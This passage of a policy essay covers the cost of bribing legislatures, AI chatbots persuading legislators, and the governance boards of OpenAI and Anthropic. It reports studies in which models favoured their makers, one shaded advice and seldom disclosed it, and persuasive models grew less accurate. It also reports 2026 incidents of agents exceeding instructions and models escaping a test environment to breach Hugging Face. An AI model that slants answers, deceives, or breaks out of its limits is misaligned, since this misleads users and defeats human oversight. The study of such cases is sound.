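If the first buyer bribes only five of the nine members, the rival can defeat the bill by winning over any one of them, so each must receive the rival's whole budget, *W*. Each extra member bribed forces the rival to divide its budget among more people. Bribing everyone is therefore cheapest, and costs 2*nW*/(*n* + 1). For 435 members this is just under 2*W*, only about 11% more than for nine. A single decision-maker would cost *W*, so replacing one person with 435 no more than doubles the price.

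With a rival budget of $10 million, the nine members would get $2 million each, for a total of $18 million. The 435 would get about $46,000 each, for a total of just under $20 million.

These figures would change if members cared about the bill. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks 2000) examined how the cheapest coalition depends on members' preferences and corrected one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for a bare majority to be cheapest. The model also leaves out the risk of exposure, which would be very high for someone trying to bribe all 435 members of the House.

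The assumption about the rival's budget is the hardest to apply to AI law. Both sides have plenty of money for lawful campaigning, and a threat to spend it against a member might partly offset a bribe. But an honest opponent won't offer a bribe, and it may not know it needs to respond. In that case the briber faces no rival, and the first model is more realistic.

### Bribes that never have to be paid

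A clever briber might get a majority for almost nothing, whatever the size of the body. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of a developer who wants to buy a green area from three neighbours for a very low price and build on it. Each neighbour would lose *L* if the sale went through, and the sale needs two votes. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus *L* if that vote is decisive.

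If the other two neighbours vote the same way, the third neighbour's vote can't change the result, and voting yes earns a penny. If the other two split, a yes vote makes the sale go through, but the developer covers the neighbour's loss and adds a penny. Each neighbour is therefore better off voting yes whatever the others do, so all three vote yes. Because the vote is 3 to 0, no single vote was decisive, and the developer gets the land for three pennies in bribes.

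The same offer works in a committee of any size, under any rule short of unanimity. Bribing a body of 435 members would cost $4.35. The members can't protect themselves by agreeing to vote no, because each would still do better by breaking the agreement. Dal Bó suggests this may help explain why some groups get political favours worth far more than they spent on influence. But politicians may also have wanted to grant some of those favours anyway.

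The offer depends on two conditions that bribers would find hard to meet. First, members must believe that the briber would pay a large sum for a decisive vote, although no court would enforce the promise. Dal Bó thinks a corporation that deals with many committees over several decades could build the necessary reputation. Second, the briber must see how everyone voted. If a bribe can depend only on the recipient's own vote, the briber must pay *L* to each member of a majority, as in the first model.

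Members may also mind voting yes even when their vote changes nothing, because of their conscience or their constituents. If that costs each of them *r*, the briber has to pay whichever is less:

$$nr\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{n+1}{2}(L+r)$$

Both amounts grow with the size of the body. Dal Bó's trick therefore makes size irrelevant only if members don't care how their votes look, and most elected legislators care a great deal.

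Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, found that if a committee and the number of votes required grow in the same proportion, the total cost of bribery rises, but more slowly than the size of the committee. In their model, members don't know how strongly their colleagues oppose the proposal, and a bribe can depend only on the recipient's own vote. In one example with three members, each member's loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Bribing two members costs 2, but bribing all three costs only about 0.89, because each then expects to be decisive less often and accepts a much smaller bribe.

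### Two small international bodies

The size of a bribe is rarely public, but governments publish how much foreign aid they give. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used aid figures to study the UN Security Council, where ten of the 15 seats rotate among countries serving two-year terms. When a country joined, its aid from the United States rose by 59% and its aid from the UN by 8%. The increase was larger in years with important diplomatic events. It began around the time the country was elected and ended soon after it left the council.

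Poverty and long-standing friendship with the United States would not usually change when a two-year term began or ended, so neither easily explains the timing of the extra aid. The countries also had a vote in the 193-member UN General Assembly before, during and after their time on the council, so the increase seems to reflect the value of a vote in the smaller body. But the Security Council can make binding decisions on war and sanctions, so its votes would be worth more even if it had 193 members too.

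The article's subtitle uses the word "bribery", but giving aid to a friendly government is usually legal. The increase also doesn't prove that the aid changed any votes. Some of it may have rewarded countries for positions they would have taken anyway.

FIFA, football's world governing body, has enlarged the group that makes one of its most valuable decisions, the choice of World Cup hosts. In December 2010, 22 members of its executive committee chose Russia for 2018 and Qatar for 2022. FIFA had suspended two other members after undercover reporters recorded them discussing money in connection with their votes. US prosecutors alleged in 2020 that several committee members had taken bribes to vote for the winners. The Russian and Qatari organizers denied wrongdoing.

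FIFA later gave the decision to its congress, where more than 200 national associations have one vote each. In 2018 the congress chose a joint bid from the United States, Canada and Mexico over Morocco's by 134 votes to 65. Winning now took about 100 votes instead of 12, so under the first model bribing a majority should cost more than eight times as much. But World Cup bidders are rivals with large budgets, so Groseclose and Snyder's model may fit better, and in that model the larger electorate adds very little to the cost.

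The change can't show which model is right, because FIFA also published each association's vote in 2018, whereas the 2010 ballot was secret. A larger body also has little to decide when there is only one option. In December 2024 the congress approved by acclamation the sole bidder, Saudi Arabia, as host of the 2034 tournament.

### Secret ballots, rotation and disclosure

With a secret ballot, a briber can't check whether members voted as they promised. This rules out Dal Bó's nearly free offer, though the briber can still promise to pay if the proposal passes. But secrecy also keeps voters from seeing which members supported a bad law, and Dal Bó assumes that they would then turn against the whole body.

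Suppose a bad law would cost each of nine members $100,000, and being held responsible for it would cost each of them another $20,000. With public votes, a briber could compensate all nine for only the damage to their reputations, a total of $180,000, because no single vote would decide the outcome. With secret votes, the briber would have to compensate five members for both losses, a total of $600,000, which is more than three times as much. If the damage to each member's reputation were $200,000 instead, the cheapest bribe would be $1.5 million under either system. Public votes would then be better, because voters could remove the members who had sold their votes and keep the honest ones.

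Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless the pressure on individual members is "strong and well advised". The requirement that pressure be well advised is a problem for AI law, since few voters study the subject and they may punish a member for a good vote. But secret votes in a legislature would stop constituents from holding members to their promises on any subject. They also wouldn't prevent members from selling speeches, amendments or letters, which is closer to what Belgian prosecutors allege.

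Requiring unanimity also defeats the nearly free offer, because every yes vote becomes decisive. But it only helps against someone who wants a proposal to pass. A company that wants to stop an AI law would need to bribe just one member. *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Diermeier and Myerson, 1999) uses a vote-buying model to show that a presidential veto and a second chamber can encourage legislators to create further obstacles inside their own chamber. These obstacles raise the price of buying a law's passage, but each one also gives opponents another place to block it.

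Rotation reduces what a briber gets for the money, because a member who leaves after two years can return fewer favours than one who serves for ten, and the briber must then start again with a successor. But this safeguard has limits. The Security Council's elected members serve two-year terms, and the extra American aid went to whichever countries held those seats. Members who can't serve another term may also be cheaper to bribe, since they no longer have to worry about reappointment.

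Disclosure works mainly by making bribes riskier to accept. If a member would lose $2 million in future income when caught, and disclosure raises the chance of being caught by ten percentage points, the member should demand at least $200,000 more. A $100,000 vote would then cost $300,000, and the five votes needed for a majority in a nine-member body would cost $1.5 million instead of $500,000. Publishing meetings and gifts can also alert a rival in time to respond, which matters most in a small body that would otherwise be cheap to buy.

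A register of lobbyists' meetings would not reveal a kickback disguised as a conference expense, though, so investigators also need access to bank records and the ability to question members. They also have to use that access competently. Belgian investigators, for example, attributed a suspicious bank account to the wrong Daniel Attard.

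## AI systems as persuaders of decision-makers

Persuading legislators through argument is legal, and anyone who can do it has no need to bribe them. This used to require a skilled person who knew the subject and had time to talk. In written conversations with members of the public, AI systems are now more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Nobody seems to have tested how well they persuade legislators, but many legislators and their staff already use the same systems at work.

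### Chatbots against debating champions

The strongest evidence comes from four experiments first reported in June 2026. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 6,923 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, which let the researchers subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

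The researchers gave the human experts several advantages. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten positions everyone would argue for. They did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, and canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

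| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, changed opinions by about 13 points on average. Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group that person came from. Forty-three debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

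The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The website stopped people from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, so a real campaigner might be faster.

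In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, while Anthropic's Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. People might be harder to persuade if they had more than £1 to lose.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

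In an earlier experiment on immigration with 5,198 participants, however, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no distinguishable difference in persuasive effect between a chatbot and a video made by people. The chatbot used an older model, and the researchers had chosen a video that was unusually persuasive in previous research. AI's advantage may therefore be smaller against the best material a human campaign can prepare in advance.

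### Persuasion and accuracy

Some of the same researchers had already studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They gave the models different instructions, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than only telling them to be persuasive.

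Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one point. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that other researchers have found larger benefits from tailoring messages to a person's psychology. If the smaller estimate is right, a campaign wouldn't need a detailed file on each legislator.

The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. A fact-checking system rated 81% of claims as accurate across all the conversations, but only about 70% in the conditions that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive. When they told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to provide facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

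The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling a model to invent information made it less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive. A model that has to make many claims may run out of accurate ones. In the 2026 experiments, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

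Downs's persuader needed only to select true facts that favoured one side. A lobbyist who relies on a chatbot may also pass on false claims without knowing it, and a legislator may not catch them. AI developers could train their own models to be more careful, but some people could still use other models to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, a small, freely available model became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o when it wrote at least 12 possible replies each time and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive.

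### Would it work on legislators?

No published experiment appears to have measured whether a conversation with an AI system changes the opinions or votes of politicians, officials or their staff. In the closest experiment, conducted in 2020 and described in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails about political issues to roughly 7,200 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote the rest. The response rates differed by only 2%, which suggests that legislators' offices could seldom tell the two apart. Response rates don't show whether the emails persuaded anyone.

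Knowing more about an issue should give legislators some protection from AI persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Legislators probably know more than most voters about taxes or schools, but they may not know more about AI, since most of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefed were only somewhat familiar with it.

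Staff also read most of what outsiders send, and few members would spend 14 minutes typing messages to an outsider's chatbot. Screening by staff protects members only if staff are harder to persuade than members are. Zelizer found that legislators responded more to a nonpartisan staffer than to lobbyists, so an argument a staffer takes from a chatbot could persuade a member more than the same argument from a company.

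Party commitments make changing a member's mind less important, because the member may still vote with the party. Unlike members, participants in the experiments risked nothing when they reported a new opinion by moving a slider. Party commitments should matter least on new questions about AI, where many parties have no settled position.

Lobbyists often know members for years, whereas the experiments paired strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not have an advantage over someone the audience already trusts. But a member who consults the same chatbot every day might come to trust it too. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading, though it would only have to last overnight if a campaign reached members the evening before a vote.

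An AI company can justify sending its best experts to meet a committee chair who can block a bill, so the low cost of AI persuasion matters less in lobbying a small body than in campaigning to millions of voters. It could help a poor advocacy group more than a rich company, which could already afford to talk to everyone who mattered. AI is more likely to affect legislators through the chatbots they and their staff choose to consult.

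### How legislators use chatbots

Both chambers of the US Congress allow members and staff to use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for official work, and the House also allows Claude. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes offices using these tools to draft speeches and amendments, sort constituents' mail and prepare for hearings. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses and help write questions for them. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert.

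The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half are in use. Offices also buy AI products separately. A CNBC analysis of House spending in the year to March 2026 found at least $113,740 in payments to identifiable AI vendors, 88% of it for ChatGPT (reported in Quartz, 2026). The analysis leaves out Copilot and free accounts, so ChatGPT's share of actual use could be quite different. OpenAI also helped run training sessions on ChatGPT for senior congressional staff.

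State legislatures are adopting AI quickly too. The Economist (2026) cites a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures in which 44% of legislative staff had used AI for work in 2025, up from 20% in 2024. In South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, state senator Amber Hulse uses AI for policy research, speeches, email and writing legislation.

Outside the United States, preliminary figures in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments* show that 88% of parliaments use AI in some way. Members often don't disclose their use of it. According to Edinburgh Napier University, researchers using detection software found AI-assisted passages in 243 of about 4,200 proposals submitted to the Westminster parliament, and none of the 243 included a disclosure. In Sweden the share of motions with such passages rose from almost nothing in 2021–22 to nearly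 one in ten in 2025–26. Detection software makes mistakes, and a member can use AI to polish a sentence without adopting any of its opinions.

Workload drives much of this use. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that he receives over 500 emails a week. AI may be adding to the workload. Marci Harris, whose nonprofit trains congressional staff, told CNBC that lobbyists and constituents now use it to send longer and more detailed material. A lobbyist's chatbot may therefore write a long brief that a legislator's chatbot shortens, and both could run on the same model.

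### Many members, few models

If members ask the same model about a bill, they will tend to get similar answers and share any mistakes in them. Using different chatbots may not solve this. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, discusses the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025, some of which fell heavily on very poor countries that buy little from the United States. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the tariff rates, and several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked how to fix trade deficits. The match suggests that different models can share a mistake, though it doesn't prove that officials used a chatbot.

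Even a slight bias can matter if everyone shares it. Suppose each member of a legislature is equally likely to vote for or against a bill to regulate AI, independently of the others. Then they all consult a chatbot that is slightly biased against regulation, which raises each member's chance of voting no from 50% to 55%.

| Members | Chance that the bill fails without the chatbot | Chance that it fails with the chatbot |
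|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 62% |
| 101 | 50% | 84% |
| 435 | 50% | 98% |

As in Condorcet's arithmetic, the bias is more likely to decide the result in a larger body. Real legislatures are less exposed because most members have already made up their minds. Voters use the same chatbots, so a referendum would have a more extreme version of this problem. It would also be harder to fix, because a legislature can change which tools its offices buy, but nobody can do that for millions of voters.

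Companies that make chatbots have an interest in how those chatbots answer questions about AI law. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek were more favourable when the story was about their own maker. They found no evidence of this for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. One of the most extreme answers, from a DeepSeek model, was that OpenAI's accusation of improper data use was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more.

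The average bias was much smaller. xAI's models had the highest score, at 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means a model is entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. Finke and Casper couldn't tell whether the companies had intended the bias. A legislator reading one answer wouldn't notice it, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many answers.

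Another set of tests, in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), gave mixed results. In one test, users mentioned a possible investment and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI, and seldom disclosed that this had affected its answer. OpenAI's models showed no bias, and Google's was slightly biased against Google. The researchers warn against using the tests to rank models, because Claude's estimates may partly reflect the two companies' finances and because most of the tests were developed on Claude. In another test, OpenAI's coding assistant gave higher grades to answers labelled as an OpenAI model's than to the same answers labelled as Claude's, but only in one of two sets of answers. A legislature therefore can't assume that a model is neutral because it passes one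 test.

A company could also deliberately bias its model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for, which would give them influence even if both sides of a debate had equal access. Legislators already have an example of such a limit in the House's version of Copilot, which will not write criticism of parties or politicians. That rule is open and applies to both parties, but a tendency to avoid criticizing AI companies might be harder to spot.

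### A substitute for lobbyists

Legislators with few staff may turn to lobbyists if they don't use a chatbot. A state senator working alone can ask an AI system to explain a bill, list the objections to it and look for gaps in a company's briefing before she meets the company. Members could do this for every subject they vote on, including the many on which no independent expert will brief them. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says ministers could similarly use AI to challenge their officials more effectively, but warns that they might become attached to superficial talking points.

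This argument is strongest when the chatbot's maker has little at stake. While working on a housing bill, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying houses, and no AI company had an obvious reason to mislead him. On an AI bill, a member could ask Claude to criticize OpenAI's proposals and ChatGPT to criticize Anthropic's, but both companies might gain if their chatbots left out the same objections.

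In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Paid human advisers had less influence.

The accuracy of AI systems' claims also has to be compared with the accuracy of what legislators would otherwise hear. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, and others made far less accurate ones. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging AI's influence by whether it resembles the way people change their minds after studying and discussing an issue in a deliberative poll, a test that a lobbyist's briefing might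 also fail.

### Proposed safeguards

The US House prohibits staff from putting constituents' information into a chatbot or using one to finalize legislation. Most staff who spoke to the Washington Post didn't know the rules, and nobody could name anyone the House or Senate had disciplined for breaking them. Senator Elissa Slotkin has stricter rules for her own office. Her staff must take AI training, can't use AI to produce final speeches, and face unannounced checks. The Inter-Parliamentary Union describes a national assembly whose charter requires staff to verify all AI-assisted work and disclose the use of AI.

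These rules help protect private data and catch obvious errors, such as a reference to a bill that doesn't exist. They would do less to catch a slight bias in what a model leaves out, because each answer can look reasonable on its own. Disclosure may not help much either. In the investment experiment, the chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

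A legislature could instead test models before buying them, by asking the same policy question many times while varying one detail. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated systems, tried this and found that changing the minister's name in a question sometimes reversed the policy a chatbot presented as best supported by the evidence. A revived Office of Technology Assessment could run such tests for Congress and include questions about the companies that make the models. It would have to repeat the tests whenever a company updated its model.

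Careful instructions are a less reliable remedy. In the grading test by Betley and colleagues, telling the coding assistants to be fair removed the bias from Anthropic's but not OpenAI's. Asking for shorter answers might work better, since AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write at their length and speed. Shorter answers are also easier to check, because a staffer can check five claims and their sources before a vote but probably not 37.

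## Appointed boards: OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees

The companies that make chatbots control how those chatbots discuss AI law, and they decide when to release a more powerful system. In most companies, stockholders elect the board that has the final say, mainly to protect their investment. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a handful of appointed people legal power over the business and a duty that extends to the public. Publius thought six or seven men deserved less trust with a given power than sixty or seventy, and these bodies are much closer to the smaller size.

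### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity. It later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but limited investors' returns and left the non-profit's board in charge. The directors chose their own successors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board, and employees with a stake in the company had no vote. In the subsidiary's operating agreement, OpenAI warned investors that the mission came before profit and that they would be wise to think of their money as a donation.

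OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Sam Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman the president and Ilya Sutskever the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work at the company. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

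Over the weekend investors pressed the directors to take Altman back. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to Altman's return. Only D'Angelo kept his seat, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him on the board.

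The board never lost a vote. Four directors remained after the dismissal, so the other three had a majority even without Sutskever. No stockholder could replace the directors, and no court had ordered them to back down. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued much the same research there, and the directors would have had legal control of a company with almost no employees.

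### Expertise or support

Ignorance about AI itself is unlikely to explain the board's defeat, since hardly any legislature could match its members' expertise. Sutskever was among the most accomplished AI researchers in the world, and Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora and had been Facebook's chief technology officer, and McCauley had co-founded a robotics company.

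The directors had less experience of boardroom fights. Sutskever testified in 2025, in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI, that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced in board matters. A more experienced board might have warned Microsoft earlier, prepared an explanation for the staff, and chosen an interim chief executive who would stand by the decision. Mira Murati, whom the board chose, soon supported Altman's return.

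The directors also lacked information, by Toner's account. She said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events, concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

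A lack of outside support explains the reversal better than a lack of knowledge about AI. Every legal step the directors took had worked, and they gave in only when the people they needed threatened to leave. The two explanations overlap, though, because better information might have helped the directors win some of those people over, and a skilled board looks for support before it acts. Many of the staff admired Altman, and they had money at stake, so it's hard to tell from one case how they would have reacted to a full account of the evidence.

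Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that a company's internal governance can't reliably withstand pressure to make a profit, and that governments therefore need to regulate. They had an interest in blaming the structure for what critics called their own mistakes, but the events fit their argument.

### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

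The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had reviewed the plan and obtained conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can require the company to reduce a risk and can stop a release. When the restructuring took effect, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee. Its other three members were D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer.

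Unlike with the 2023 board, two state officials have the legal standing to object if the company ignores this committee. The committee still depends on the company for most of its information. Kolter was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. He can observe the company board's meetings but can't vote.

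It isn't known whether the committee has ever used its strongest power. In late 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and within days it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) both quote Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither reports that the committee was involved.

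The committee may have insisted on both decisions in private. Or managers may have acted first because they expected it to object, much as atomic energy officials usually reached an agreement with Congress's joint committee before it could use its veto. The committee may also have had little to do with either decision. The managers had their own reasons to be careful, since agents had broken into another company that summer and politicians were calling for limits. Without minutes or a public statement, outsiders can't tell whether the committee deserves credit for the caution or blame for what went wrong earlier.

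The power to stop a release would not have prevented the break-in. According to CBS News, OpenAI was still testing the two models that escaped from an isolated environment and breached Hugging Face. To prevent such incidents, a committee has to examine how the company trains and tests its models before anyone proposes to release them.

### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and chose a different design. Their company has been a public benefit corporation since 2021, which allows its directors to consider the public's interests. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) points out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the public can't make them do so. Anthropic therefore gave a special class of stock, Class T, to five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The trustees can't sell the stock or earn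 anything from it, but they can use it to elect some of the directors.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Paul Christiano was an AI safety researcher, Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and the other three led charitable organizations. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which protects them from investors. But Anthropic also says they choose new trustees "in consultation with" the company, so the people the trustees are meant to check have some say in who joins them.

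*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that the trustees are entitled to advance notice of certain major decisions. Anthropic also consults them on changes to its safety policy and gives them reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards before its release, so they should learn of a launch before the public does. But the company writes these reports, so if one misses a danger, all five trustees are likely to miss it too.

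Anthropic expected the trust to intervene only in rare, extreme decisions, such as whether to test a model thoroughly for catastrophic risks or rush to be first to market.

### Three directors and a disputed fourth

At first the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and it was meant to elect two later and then three, a majority. The board now has seven seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, states that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors.

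According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors by itself and other stockholders elect three more. The trust also nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

Anthropic's trustees could not dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive themselves, because they act only through the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could replace their three directors with people who favoured dismissal, but a majority of the seven-member board is four. If the other three sided with Amodei, the seventh director would hold the deciding vote, and the trustees could not replace that director without the founders' committee. OpenAI's board, by contrast, needed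 only a vote of its own members to dismiss Altman.

The founders also jointly control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote that share, so four of them can outvote all public investors combined.

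The trust's power to elect most of the board has also helped the founders limit that power. Because of it, the Nasdaq stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic's nominating committee must approve the seventh director. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on this committee.

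Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks these changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). His view is reasonable as long as the seventh director is independent in practice. But the founders' consent matters most when they disagree with the trustees, which is also when the public would most need the trust.

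The arrangement does protect Anthropic from outsiders who care only about profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, contrasts it with Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duties by refusing an offer as high as Elon Musk's, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse. Anthropic's founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so they have less to gain from a higher share price than most founders do.

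### Who can overrule the trustees

From the beginning, Anthropic included what it called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power. The company presented the trust as an experiment and wanted a way to correct it.

Critics thought this might leave the trust with no power. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from 2024, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the terms or showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The 2026 filing made much more of the arrangement public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post in his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

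Anthropic's employees would thus have a formal version of the influence that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. Employees other than the founders will receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain limited matters. If the trustees tried to force out a popular chief executive, his staff could help the founders change the rules without having to threaten to resign.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough of the founders have left. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, which slows hostile takeovers because a buyer can't replace all the directors at once. Until then, as Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors told the New York Times, "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves".

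### The trustees and their record

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who led a global health charity when he became a trustee, chairs the trust. Christiano, the trustee with the deepest knowledge of AI safety research, left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Later appointees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group on frontier AI, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

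That mix might still suit the trust. It has less technical expertise than OpenAI's board had in 2023, but Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and knows what it takes to defend an unpopular decision. The trustees could more easily hire someone to explain a safety test than someone with the standing to oppose a chief executive and his investors.

The trust's visible record consists mostly of appointments. In May 2025 it put Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, on the board, and he is now its lead independent director. Shah cited his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society, as Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reports. Hastings had also served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, so he understands large technology companies, though someone with that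 background may be inclined to trust their managers.

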